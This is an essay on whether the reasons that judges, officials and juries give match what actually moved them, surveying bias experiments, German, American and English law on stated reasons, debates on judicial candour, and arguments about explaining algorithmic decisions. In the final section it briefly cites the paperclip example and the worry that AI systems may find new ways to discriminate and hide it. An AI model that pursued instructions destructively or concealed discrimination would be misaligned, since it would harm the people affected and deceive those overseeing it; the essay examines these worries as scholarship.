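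In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. The participants noticed the switch immediately only about one time in eight. Otherwise they usually gave reasons as readily as for their real choices, and some praised a feature, such as a pair of earrings, that only the rejected face had. The experimenters called this *choice blindness*.

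The experiment shows that a detailed, fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reasons came before the choice. It can't show how often judges are mistaken about their reasons, because the choices it tested took seconds and had no consequences. A judge who had worked on a case for weeks would notice if somebody changed which side had won.

Asking judges how often they are biased is not much more reliable than reading their written reasons. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) surveyed 128 Chinese judges who had just taken part in an experiment in which their feelings about the parties changed the average sentence. Asked whether such feelings influenced their decisions, about one in eight said never, and another 61% said only in extreme circumstances.

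### Intuition and the parole boards

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich have spent more than two decades testing judges at their training conferences. In a 2007 study, 252 Florida trial judges tried to solve three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. The judges solved an average of 1.23 of the three, about as many as students at good universities. The researchers concluded that judges usually start from an intuition and sometimes correct it by deliberating.

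Their 2001 study of 167 federal magistrate judges showed how this can affect a lawsuit. Some of the judges had to estimate the damages due to a badly injured man. Half of these judges first had to rule on a groundless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), the same researchers tested the influence of sympathy by giving judges short descriptions of cases and varying legally irrelevant facts about a party. Liu reports that these facts strongly affected the decisions. But the judges in such studies read a summary, often no longer than a page, and gave no reasons, so the studies provide evidence only about how judges reach decisions.

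*Realist theory of adjudication to the test of cognitive science* (Serpe, 2025) relates this psychology to Frank's account of judging. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares conscious reasoning to a rider on an elephant, whose main job is to speak for the animal. Daniel Kahneman gives slow, deliberate thinking more power, since it may adjust or overrule an intuition as well as endorse or rationalise it. Haidt's account fits the pessimists' view, while Kahneman's fits the view that writing constrains judges. A survey of biases cannot show which account is right, because both expect judges to have biased intuitions.

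In the best-known study in this field, published in 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analyzed 1,112 real rulings by Israeli parole boards under eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break to eat. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to deny the request.

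This would be a striking example of an unstated cause, since no judge would give the approach of lunch as a reason for a decision. But the cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who replied in the same year, found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last, who succeed less often at any time of day. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

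Another problem, which Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016, is that granting a request took longer than refusing it. If a judge can roughly tell how long a case will take and avoids starting a long one just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner simulated such judges, and their rate of favourable rulings fell steeply towards the break even though the simulation did not include hunger. He did not prove that real judges plan their sessions this way or that tiredness has no effect. But the original figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect of tiredness, and the study should not serve as proof that meals decide cases.

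### Writing first and deciding afterwards

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested directly whether writing reasons changes what judges decide. The figures below come from an earlier version of the research in his dissertation. He recruited 145 judges from Zhejiang attending a training course. They read about a case in which three men robbed Ms Long in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them to recover her wallet and hit them, killing one. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and was guilty of manslaughter.

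Half the judges also learned that Ms Long was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, for which she would face a separate trial. Some judges ruled as soon as they had read the case, some had to write down their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before ruling. The table gives the average sentence in years.

| | No mention of a bribe | The money was a bribe |
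|---|---|---|
| Judges ruled at once | 0.74 | 2.04 |
| Judges wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Judges waited for a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Judges who ruled at once gave the corrupt official 15 months more than the woman whose honesty nobody had questioned. Among judges who wrote their reasons before ruling, the difference was about four months. The irrelevant detail therefore had less influence when judges wrote reasons first.

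Liu also tested whether writing weakened the effect of every fact. In a second case, a worker whose wages were three months late stole from his colleagues. Half the judges learned that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. This information added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first. Writing seems to have weakened the influence of the bribe but not that of the earlier conviction.

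The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had about 25 judges, and the key comparison, between the 15-month gap and the four-month gap, only just reached the weakest conventional level of statistical significance. The share of judges who convicted Ms Long did not differ reliably between any of the groups. Some judges may also have thought the bribe was legally relevant, because someone defending money she has no right to keep is in a weaker position than someone defending her own.

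The judges who waited for a minute did as well as those who wrote, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. Both groups took longer and were less confident, at about 65%, than the judges who ruled at once, at 72%. This fits the reports of opinions that "won't write" better than it fits Simon's account, in which the judge ends up certain. But waiting a minute is much less work than writing a judgment, and if it works equally well, reducing bias is not a strong argument for requiring a written judgment.

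In another experiment in the dissertation, all the judges wrote reasons, and the only difference was whether they did so before or after giving their verdict. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured a pedestrian, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. He was made to pay in full by 24 of the 37 judges who gave their reasons first, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave the verdict first. The effect is large and statistically solid. Liu regards it as a sign that the judges who gave reasons first judged more carefully, because they kept closer to the law, but a reader who thinks the court should have spared the man will think the result is worse. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on this conflict between a rule and a fair result, which also test whether a court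 that has departed from a rule in a hard case then does so in an easy one.

The order of deciding and writing may help to explain why having to give reasons did so little for Vuković. The American judges knew from their invitation that they would have to write a paragraph at the end, but expecting this did not remove the gap between the two generals. As Liu points out, they wrote it after reaching a verdict. If writing helps mainly before judges commit themselves, courts that vote first and assign the opinion afterwards are using it at the wrong time. This is a guess from experiments in two countries with different cases, but it would be easy to test.

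The published version of Liu's research also includes judges who left the writing to someone else, and delegation made the bias stronger. A judge who only edits a clerk's draft may therefore miss the struggle with the text that Oldfather described and also be more biased, perhaps because knowing that someone else will supply the arguments makes it easier to follow a first impression.

### Which audiences make people careful

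A judge who writes reasons usually also has to answer to someone for them, and this might matter more than the writing. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify oneself does not generally improve judgment. It makes people think more carefully when they learn of it before forming a view, don't know what the audience wants to hear, and face an audience that is well informed and cares how they reached their conclusion. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it. Those who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments to defend it, and some biases get stronger.

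In an experiment that Lerner, Tetlock and Julie Goldberg published in 1998, participants who had watched a film that made them angry punished careless people in unrelated cases more severely, but the anger had less influence on those who expected to explain their decisions to an expert. The participants were students, so the result may not carry over to judges.

Liu tried something similar with judges in a case about life insurance. He told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning, with the judges' names removed. This made no difference, as 16 of the 25 judges in this group awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of the 29 who heard nothing about students. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions may explain this, because an anonymous judge has little to fear from a class of students. A trial judge who does not know which appeal judges will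 read the judgment is much better placed to benefit from scrutiny, though one who has worked under the same appeal panel for ten years may just learn what it likes.

### Cases that could go either way

Almost all of these experiments use cases that the researchers balanced so that either result was defensible. They need such cases because no detail can change the ruling if every judge would rule the same way. But this makes the size of an effect in the laboratory a poor guide to its size in the courts. Berdejó and Chen cite one judge's estimate that the law leaves only 5 to 15% of cases open. If 10% of cases were open and a party's character changed the ruling in 45% of those, it would change 4.5% of all rulings. However, the estimate probably refers to questions of law, and cases that depend on whom to believe may be open far more often.

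Mock cases also differ from real ones in that nobody goes to prison, no colleague objects to the draft, and no higher court will read it. Several of the American judges complained that they had too little time, and one wrote that the outcome could have been completely different with a normal period of review. Spamann and colleagues reply that single judges decide many real cases in about an hour, from the papers alone. They also report that four judges, some of whom had not yet agreed to take part, hesitated to "decide" such a grave case so quickly, which suggests that they took the task seriously. It's hard to say which way the artificial setting skews the results. A real judge has more time to correct a first impression, but she also sees the defendant, which may stir stronger feelings than reading about him in a brief.

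### Testing real courts

The US federal appeal courts assign cases to judges at random, as an experiment would, so over many cases the judges face similar disputes. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* uses this to compare the reasoning of judges appointed by different parties, as well as their votes. If two groups of judges receive the same mix of cases and cite different precedents, the difference comes from the judges. But this method cannot show what would happen if judges did not have to write reasons.

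Researchers can also change what information is available to judges deciding real cases. For *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases, and the researchers published a random selection of them. Judges cited the cases with published articles more often and described them in language similar to the students'. The researchers could therefore trace an influence that few judges would think of acknowledging.

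A test of written reasons would have to combine two such interventions. A court could choose a type of application it handles in large numbers and have a clerk remove details such as the applicant's name and place of birth from a random half of the files. In a random half of cases, it would also require the judge to write short reasons before entering the decision. The difference in decisions between complete and edited files would show how much the removed details matter. If that difference is smaller where judges write reasons, writing them protects applicants against bias. The researchers could also check whether the reasons ever mention the details that changed the results.

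Such a test needs many cases. Suppose half of all applications succeed, the details shift the success rate by ten percentage points, and writing reasons reduces that shift to five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, the court would need about 12,500 cases, and more if a few judges decided most of them. It could begin with decisions for which the law does not require reasons, such as some refusals of permission to appeal, so that no applicant would lose an explanation she was entitled to.

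## Whether the law requires the true reasons or only sufficient ones

Kischel thinks that a statement of reasons should report what led to the decision, while Neumann thinks that it should show that the decision is right. Legal systems have not chosen between these views, and their requirements depend largely on who made the decision. A German authority has to state the grounds that led to its decision, but an English jury can convict without giving reasons.

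### German authorities and the grounds that moved them

Under § 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision must state the main factual and legal grounds that *bewogen haben* ("moved") the authority to make it. If the authority had discretion, the statement should also show which considerations the authority started from. Bavaria's procedure act (*BayVwVfG*) uses the same verb. According to *Administrative Procedures Act* (BMI, 1976), the interior ministry's introduction to the statute, all the German states either largely copy the federal act or refer to it. German welfare offices follow a separate code for social benefits, with the same wording. The federal act exempts some decisions from the duty to give reasons, including those that simply grant an application and certain automated ones.

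Kischel lists a ban on pretexts among the principles that govern official reasons. The welfare official breaks it if she cites the missing bank statement even though she remembers that the interview decided the matter. If she has sincerely come to believe that the missing statement decided it, she satisfies the duty as Kischel understands it, because she reports what she thinks her reason was.

Breaking the duty often makes no difference to the outcome. If the law allows only one result, a court will normally uphold the decision on any ground that supports it, including one the official never thought of. Under § 46 of the act, nobody can have a decision annulled merely for an error of procedure or form that clearly did not affect the result. An authority that gave no reasons can still supply them during the lawsuit. If an authority had decided the case of a tenant like Mr Keller, the tenant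 would gain nothing by proving that the official disliked him.

This changes when the official has discretion. Under her rules, she *may* refuse an incomplete application, and German courts leave that choice to her. They check whether she stayed within the limits of her power and used it for its purpose. Durner's lecture slides, *Ermessen und Beurteilungsspielräume der Verwaltung* (2021), list the usual errors. An authority may overlook that it has discretion, ignore a relevant factor, or rely on extraneous considerations that are incompatible with the purpose of the power. These are all faults in how the decision was reached, and a court can set a refusal aside because of them even if an official who made no such error could also have refused.

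The applicant still needs evidence, and German law treats officials' drafts differently from judges'. Under § 29 of the act, as published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz), an authority may withhold draft decisions from the people concerned only until its procedure ends. An applicant who later sues might therefore find a draft that mentions the interview. The code for the administrative courts, by contrast, keeps judges' drafts closed permanently.

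### New grounds during a lawsuit

§ 114 of the same court code seems to undo much of this, because it lets an authority supplement its discretionary considerations in court, months or years after the decision. Suppose the welfare office's lawyer points out that the applicant had also ignored two letters asking for documents. The lawyer is only completing the official's explanation if she had those letters in mind when she refused. If nobody thought of them until the lawsuit, they can't have been among the grounds for her decision, which are what § 39 requires.

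German courts deal with the tension by treating a proper supplement as a change to the decision itself. In effect, the authority makes a new decision to maintain the refusal, based on the new considerations. This explains why the authority has to announce a supplement clearly, and why some grounds come too late. An authority that did not realise it had discretion generally cannot exercise it for the first time in court. Nor can it replace its grounds so thoroughly that it is defending a different decision. VGH München's *Beschluss v. 20.02.2026* (2026), an order of Bavaria's higher administrative court, applied that limit in the case of an Afghan man who had submitted a forged threatening letter that he believed was genuine. The authority had revoked its promise to admit him to Germany, and the court refused to consider grounds that the authority first raised during the proceedings.

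The hardest case for this solution came before the Federal Administrative Court (2011), in *Ausweisung; Nachholung einer Ermessensentscheidung im verwaltungsgerichtlichen Verfahren*. An Iraqi man had served a prison sentence for raping a fifteen-year-old girl, and the immigration authority had expelled him under a rule that left it no choice. While his lawsuit was pending, Germany recognised him as a refugee because he was a Yazidi, so the authority now had to weigh his interests against the public's. It did so in a letter to the court and maintained the expulsion. The lower courts held that § 114 allows an authority to add to its earlier exercise of discretion but not to exercise discretion for the first time. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed, at least where the need for discretion arises only after the claim is filed. It explained that the usual limit exists to make authorities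 use their discretion carefully from the outset, and this authority had no discretion at the outset.

The man objected that an authority no longer decides with an open mind during a lawsuit. The court replied that the authority would not automatically have to pay the costs if it dropped the expulsion because of new circumstances, and that judges would review the new reasoning too. It added that the legislature had evidently not considered the worry serious enough. The point about costs removes one incentive to stick to the decision. But Lerner and Tetlock's findings on commitment suggest that the authority may defend its decision even without that incentive, and judges who review its arguments will mostly learn only whether those arguments are sound.

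The court did set strict conditions. The authority must say which of its old considerations it still relies on and must separate its new grounds from its lawyers' arguments. The person affected must have time to answer, and any remaining doubt about the content of the supplement counts against the authority. These conditions let that person contest the reasons now offered, but they can't show whether the authority was ever willing to change its mind.

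### Three American cases

American law holds a federal agency more firmly to the reasons it originally gave. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a utility company needed the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to approve its reorganisation. The company's managers had bought its preferred stock while the plans were under discussion, and the Commission refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people who manage others' property, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The Commission might have justified the same order from its own experience of reorganisations, but it had not, and the Court would not supply that justification for it.

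The Commission then reissued the order, citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, mocked the idea that the Commission had drawn on long experience of a problem it had never faced before. The case can be read as a clear example of reasons written to fit a result. *Chenery* requires the agency itself, rather than its lawyers or a sympathetic court, to take responsibility for the reason, but it does not prevent the agency from writing that reason to fit a result.

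In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have had to testify about how he set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers had obtained permission to question him under oath about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court reasoned that judges may not be questioned in this way and that an official who decides after a formal hearing deserves the same respect. In 1971 it allowed exceptions where an agency has made no formal findings or where there is a strong showing of bad faith.

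Together these cases give agencies an opportunity to hide their real reasons behind respectable ones. An agency knows that courts will judge its decision by the reason it publishes and will rarely let anyone ask whether that reason was the real one. The Supreme Court confronted this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

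The documents suggested otherwise. Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and nothing from that period showed any interest in voting rights. His staff first tried to get immigration officials, who had no part in enforcing the act, to request the data. The Justice Department asked for the question only after Ross contacted the Attorney General.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), five justices held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably support adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. A different majority of five still set his decision aside because his explanation, that the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only justice in both majorities, wrote that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that accepting contrived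 reasons would defeat that purpose. If the law required only sufficient reasons, the first majority's holding should have been enough to uphold the decision.

The census decision does not require agencies to disclose all their motives. Roberts accepted that officials often have political motives besides the reasons they state, and that an unstated motive does not by itself invalidate a decision. The Court rejected the agency's explanation because it seemed to have played no real part in the agency's choice. So *Chenery* determines which reasons a court examines, *Morgan* requires the court to presume that they are honest, and the census case lets a challenger rebut that presumption with strong evidence. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that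 opponents of any policy would now search the files for signs of pretext.

Few challengers will find evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. Those in the census case had thousands of pages of internal documents about a decision that many officials had discussed for a year, whereas the welfare official discussed her refusal with nobody. Even a successful challenge may only delay the decision, since the agency can make it again for a different reason, as the Commission did in *Chenery*. Ross had no time to do this because the government had to print the census forms, and it dropped the citizenship question within weeks.

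### The letter that could not be corrected

In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the English Court of Appeal heard a challenge to the council's refusal to house a family who had left accommodation in Greece. The council's letter had explained why it considered them intentionally homeless, but a council officer later gave the court a substantially different reason. The court did not let the council rely on the new reason, and it set the refusal aside.

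Lord Justice Hutchison said that later evidence about the reasons for a decision should generally be for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a slip of the pen or explain an ambiguous phrase. But a statute required the council to give its reasons with the decision, and a family has to decide from the council's letter whether to go to court. Councils would also have less incentive to write the letter carefully if they could replace their reasons afterwards.

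The rule applies even when the official's later account is the true one. Suppose the welfare official tells an English court that, contrary to her letter, she really refused because the applicant seemed to be hiding savings. She is now telling the truth, but it can't save the refusal. *Ermakov* holds officials to the reasons they stated, which gives them an incentive to get the letter right when they write it.

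American law reaches a similar result. In 2020, when the Supreme Court reviewed the decision to end a programme protecting immigrants who had arrived as children, it said that an agency whose reasons a court has found inadequate may explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but may not defend the old decision with new reasons. The German supplement under § 114 also counts as a renewed decision, but the authority can make it during the court proceedings.

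### Judges and juries

The German code for the administrative courts, in language much like that of § 39, requires a judgment to state the grounds that guided the judges' conviction. But a higher court will uphold a judgment whose reasons are wrong if the result is right on other grounds. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court noted that American appeal courts do the same with trial courts' judgments and explained why agencies are different. A higher court may answer a question of law itself, so sending the case back would be pointless. But if it supplied the missing reason for an agency's decision, it would be making a policy choice that the legislature gave to the agency. The rule that an agency's decision can be upheld only on the reasons the agency gave is therefore mainly about who has the power to decide.

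One German rule is meant to keep judges' written reasons close to their deliberations. A court may announce a judgment before it has written the reasons, but in 1993 a joint panel of Germany's highest courts ruled that reasons submitted more than five months later count as missing. By then, the judges may no longer remember well enough what persuaded them. Kischel therefore discusses late reasons as reconstruction rather than reproduction. The rule rests on the assumption that judges can give an accurate account if they write soon enough, so it would not help a judge like the one Hutcheson describes, who loses sight of the process once he has decided.

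Juries in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, usually give no reasons, and the law protects their deliberations. American courts generally refuse to hear jurors' testimony about what happened in the jury room, even to show that a verdict was careless. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), after two jurors reported that a third had argued for a conviction because the defendant was Mexican. A judge may now consider a juror's statement if it shows that racial prejudice was a significant motive for that juror's vote to convict.

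In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a fair trial does not always require a jury to give reasons. But the accused must be able to understand the verdict, for example from the judge's directions or from precise questions that the jurors had to answer. The answers can show which facts the jurors accepted, but not why they believed one witness over another.

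### When motives matter

The following table compares these deciders.

| Who decides | Reasons the law requires | Can other reasons save the decision later? | When actual motives matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| German authority with discretion | The grounds that moved it | Yes, if it supplements them properly in court | It relied on extraneous considerations |
| American federal agency | Its grounds at the time | Only through a new decision | Strong evidence shows a pretext |
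| English council refusing housing | Reasons given with the decision | Rarely | It acted for an improper purpose |
| Judge | Usually a reasoned judgment | Yes, a higher court can supply them | There is evidence of bias |
| Common-law jury | None | Not applicable | In the United States, a juror voted out of racial prejudice |

Courts examine actual motives mainly where the decider had a real choice or where the law forbids a particular ground. In those cases, a decision can look lawful and still be wrong. The English case *Porter v Magill* (2001) concerned Westminster's Conservative leaders, who had sold council homes in marginal wards because they expected the buyers to vote Conservative. Councils had the power to sell homes, and a housing policy could have justified sales, but the House of Lords held that the council could not use that power to win elections.

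Courts treat the written justification as the decision where they can check the result themselves, or where questioning officials would do more harm than good. They also want evidence from outside the text before they will doubt it, so even a correct suspicion is not enough on its own. The census case depended on internal documents, and *Peña-Rodriguez* on jurors who came forward.

These rules leave a gap in Ms Lind's case. Her judge had a choice and used a ground that no court would defend, so his motive matters as much as that of any official with discretion. But nobody may question him about it, his drafts stay confidential, and an appeal court can uphold the eviction for reasons of its own. There are good arguments for this protection. If every losing party could cross-examine the judge, few cases would end, and judges might start deciding with that questioning in mind. But the protection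 also means that the law largely relies on a judge's own willingness to be honest.

### Whether judges owe the public their real reasons

David Shapiro made the standard case for judges giving their true reasons in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). Shapiro argued that judges have power over people who did not choose them, and that having to give reasons others can attack is one of the main restraints on that power. A judge who feels free to misstate the reasons escapes this restraint, because critics will attack an argument that never mattered to the outcome. Shapiro considered several excuses for lying, including keeping the law continuous, getting along with colleagues and withholding knowledge from the public that might do harm, and found them generally insufficient.

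Shapiro's standard is sincerity, which a judge meets by believing what the opinion says. He expressly left self-deception aside. Judges can therefore fulfil the duty, but this standard weakens the argument from restraint. If Ms Lind's judge sincerely but mistakenly believes that her probation decided the matter, her lawyer will attack the wrong reason, just as if the judge had lied. Shapiro can answer that a duty has to be within a person's control, and that stopping deliberate lies is worthwhile even if honest mistakes remain.

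In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) went further and suggested that judges may do better if they don't examine their own thinking too closely. He wanted them to be *candid*, never offering a reason they know does not persuade them, but he doubted that they should be *introspective*, critically examining their own minds for error and self-deception. Most scholars who criticised judges had demanded both.

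Altman's argument relies on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their conduct conflicts with their ideals. Suppose a judge believes, with some exaggeration, that she can and should decide almost every case by following the law. If she departs from the law too often or too blatantly, she will feel the conflict and may change her behaviour, which would bring her belief closer to the truth. If somebody proved to her how often she fails, she might instead give up the ideal. Altman contrasts her with a judge whom the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy imagined. That judge starts with the outcome he wants, and legal rules stop him only when he cannot find a plausible way around them.

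Altman admits that this is a strange kind of justification, because it works less well on people who know about it. As an analogy, he describes a child trapped under a tree that three adults cannot lift. A couple looking for their daughter might find the strength to lift it if they mistook the child for her, but explaining this to them would destroy the effect. Many philosophers reject such justifications for public institutions. Altman replies that he doesn't propose to deceive anyone, and that a judge could read his argument and accept it. Altman asks only that critics not set out to destroy a useful belief.

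The best objection, which Altman recognises, is that the same discomfort can lead a judge to overlook her bias instead of correcting it. The Chinese judges in Liu's survey mostly trusted themselves to keep their feelings out of their rulings, but that confidence had not protected the defendants. This doesn't refute Altman, because nobody tested whether the same judges would have been fairer if they had seen themselves more accurately. Courts can also avoid the dilemma by removing irrelevant personal details from files, which doesn't require judges to examine their own minds.

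Scott Idleman, in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995), accepted the value of candour but denied that it always comes first. He argued that a prudent judge also considers how an opinion will affect public confidence in the courts and their ability to function. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned similarly when he drafted *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in American public schools. He told his colleagues that the opinion should be short, readable by the public and, above all, not accusatory. The opinion says little about why the southern states had segregated their schools.

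*Brown* supports leaving things out more than saying something false. Warren omitted an accusation but did not invent a reason. A false reason also misleads the judges who later apply the ruling. Letting courts decide when frankness would damage them is another problem, because they have an interest in the answer and nobody outside can check it. Idleman could reply that judges already decide what to omit from every opinion, so it is better that they do it with the consequences in mind.

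Micah Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) therefore separates sincerity from candour. A judge may keep some considerations private, but must believe that the published reasons justify the ruling. Schwartzman bases this duty on what makes public power legitimate. People who lose a case have to obey a ruling they may reject, so the judge owes them a justification that at least the judge accepts. This duty is easier to defend than a duty to confess every motive, and it fits the census case, in which Roberts tolerated additional motives but not a contrived reason. But it is too weak to help Ms Lind. Her judge may well believe that her probation justifies the eviction, and he would then be sincere in Schwartzman's sense even though he would have ruled differently if he had not disliked her accent.

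Mathilde Cohen argued in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010) that a duty to give reasons does not automatically include a duty to believe them. Her position becomes more attractive when several judges decide a case together. If three judges agree to evict a tenant for three different reasons, the one who writes for them may have to adopt an argument she finds weaker than her own. The tenant can still examine that argument, challenge it on appeal and hold the court to it in later cases.

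Schwartzman's side can answer that the last of these benefits depends on somebody believing the argument. A judge who never accepted a reason has little cause to follow it in the next tenant's case, and lawyers who rely on the opinion will then advise their clients wrongly. Judges who sit together can warn lawyers by describing the argument in the opinion as common ground, or by writing separately. When a judge sits alone and does not believe her own reasons, there is no compromise to explain and no colleague who believes them.

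## Whether machines differ from human decision-makers in this respect

The judges in the war crimes experiment could not, or did not, report that the general's identity had influenced them. Appeal courts routinely accept reasons like theirs. It can therefore seem unfair to reject a scoring system because nobody can say exactly how it produced a score. The argument from *equal opacity* runs as follows:

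1. People often cannot report what caused their decisions, and they may make up the reasons afterwards.
2. The law accepts reasons from them all the same.
3. Machines can supply reasons that are at least as good.
4. The law should therefore ask no more of machines than it asks of people.

### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) made the best-known version of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They supported a right to an explanation of automated decisions but objected to the kind of explanation others were demanding. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had said that nobody should use an AI system that substantially affects people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers cannot meet this standard. A judge can say how much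 weight she gave a defendant's remorse in sentencing, but nobody, including the judge, can observe how she arrived at that weight. They also feared that the committee's rule would keep machine learning out of the fields where it could do the most good.

Zerilli and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her evening better than a description of her neurons would. Zerilli and colleagues thought that people affected by automated decisions need a similar kind of explanation. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. A separate program can work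 this out by changing the system's inputs and recording how the output changes, without describing the system's internal connections.

They thought the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They also accepted that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. This is a large concession, because offices often buy such systems hoping they will do better than the staff.

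The legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer argues that regulating AI transparency is easier than many people assume, because the law has long experience with human decision-makers, who are also partly opaque. He quotes the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who described a human being as a device that one can use without knowing its algorithm. Lawyers have never had access to an official's brain, so they rely on other means, such as duties to give reasons. Wischmeyer distinguishes reasons from causal explanations but thinks both need supporting institutions to be effective.

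These instruments can help with machines too. But the law is lenient towards people partly because asking more of them would be a burden, which is one reason why losing parties may not cross-examine a judge. Testing a scoring system places no such burden on it, and an examiner can repeat the tests as often as necessary. The second step of the argument is therefore true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own.

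### Unfamiliar errors

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if machines are as transparent as people, this is not enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are fairly stable and uniform, and people know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems learn quickly, from very different data and with different goals. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this fulfils its instructions, which no human would do. His more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms, in two kinds of situation.

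In the welfare office, a supervisor knows that officials may turn against applicants who look away. A scoring system might mark down people who submit their forms after midnight, and nobody would think to check for that. This is a better reason to test the system before using it than to demand a longer letter, because the time of day would appear in the letter only if someone had already found the problem. Hill's point also depends on the kind of machine, since a table that awards points for five listed facts is more predictable than any official.

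### People who live up to their reasons

Uwe Peters starts from what people do after they have explained themselves. His argument against equal opacity can be put in five steps:

1. Someone who gives a reason for a decision commits herself to deciding by it in future, and other people criticise her if she does not.
2. She therefore tends to bring her later decisions into line with the reason, even if something else moved her the first time.
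3. A program that explains another system's outputs has no influence on how that system works.
4. A person's mistaken explanation can therefore become accurate, while a program's stays wrong until somebody repairs it.
5. So human reasons are sometimes a better guide to a decider's behaviour than machine explanations are.

Suppose a system predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and relies on their ethnicity. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so a second program, designed to explain the predictions, reports that the system relies on age. This explanation will often predict the score correctly, but it will fail for anyone whose age and ethnicity do not match the usual pattern. A parole officer who gave age as the reason for a decision would tend to consider age in the next one. Peters doesn't think developers could simply let the explaining program influence later decisions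 in the same way. If it made the first system follow the simple reasons it reports, the parole office would no longer need the complicated system, and would lose whatever accuracy the complexity had provided.

He finds support in later experiments on choice blindness. People who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it when the experimenters showed them the same pair again. In another study, experimenters gave participants false feedback about their answers to a political question. Many adopted the opinion attributed to them and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

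This is good evidence that giving reasons can change people, but the change may come too late or be for the worse. If Ms Lind's judge applies his stated reason consistently, he will also evict the next tenant on probation, whatever her accent. His judgments will then be easier to predict, but Ms Lind will still have lost her flat, and the next tenant will lose hers because of a rule that began as a cover for prejudice.

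Peters also argues that if people were routinely wrong about their reasons, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, which rarely happens. That may hold among doctors who discuss their patients every morning, but we can infer little from it about a welfare office, where each applicant sees one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Peters doesn't claim that people are more transparent overall, and he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

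### The considerations an official acted on

According to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, the equal-opacity argument looks for human reasons in the wrong place. They reason roughly like this:

1. Administrative law asks for an official's motivating reasons, the considerations that she acted on.
2. Processes in her brain cause the decision but do not justify it, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow them.
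3. Her motivating reasons are accessible, because people can ask her for them and examine her answer.
4. An inscrutable algorithm produces a prediction without revealing any considerations that people could examine in this way.
5. An authority that relies on such a prediction therefore fails to provide something that a human official could have provided.

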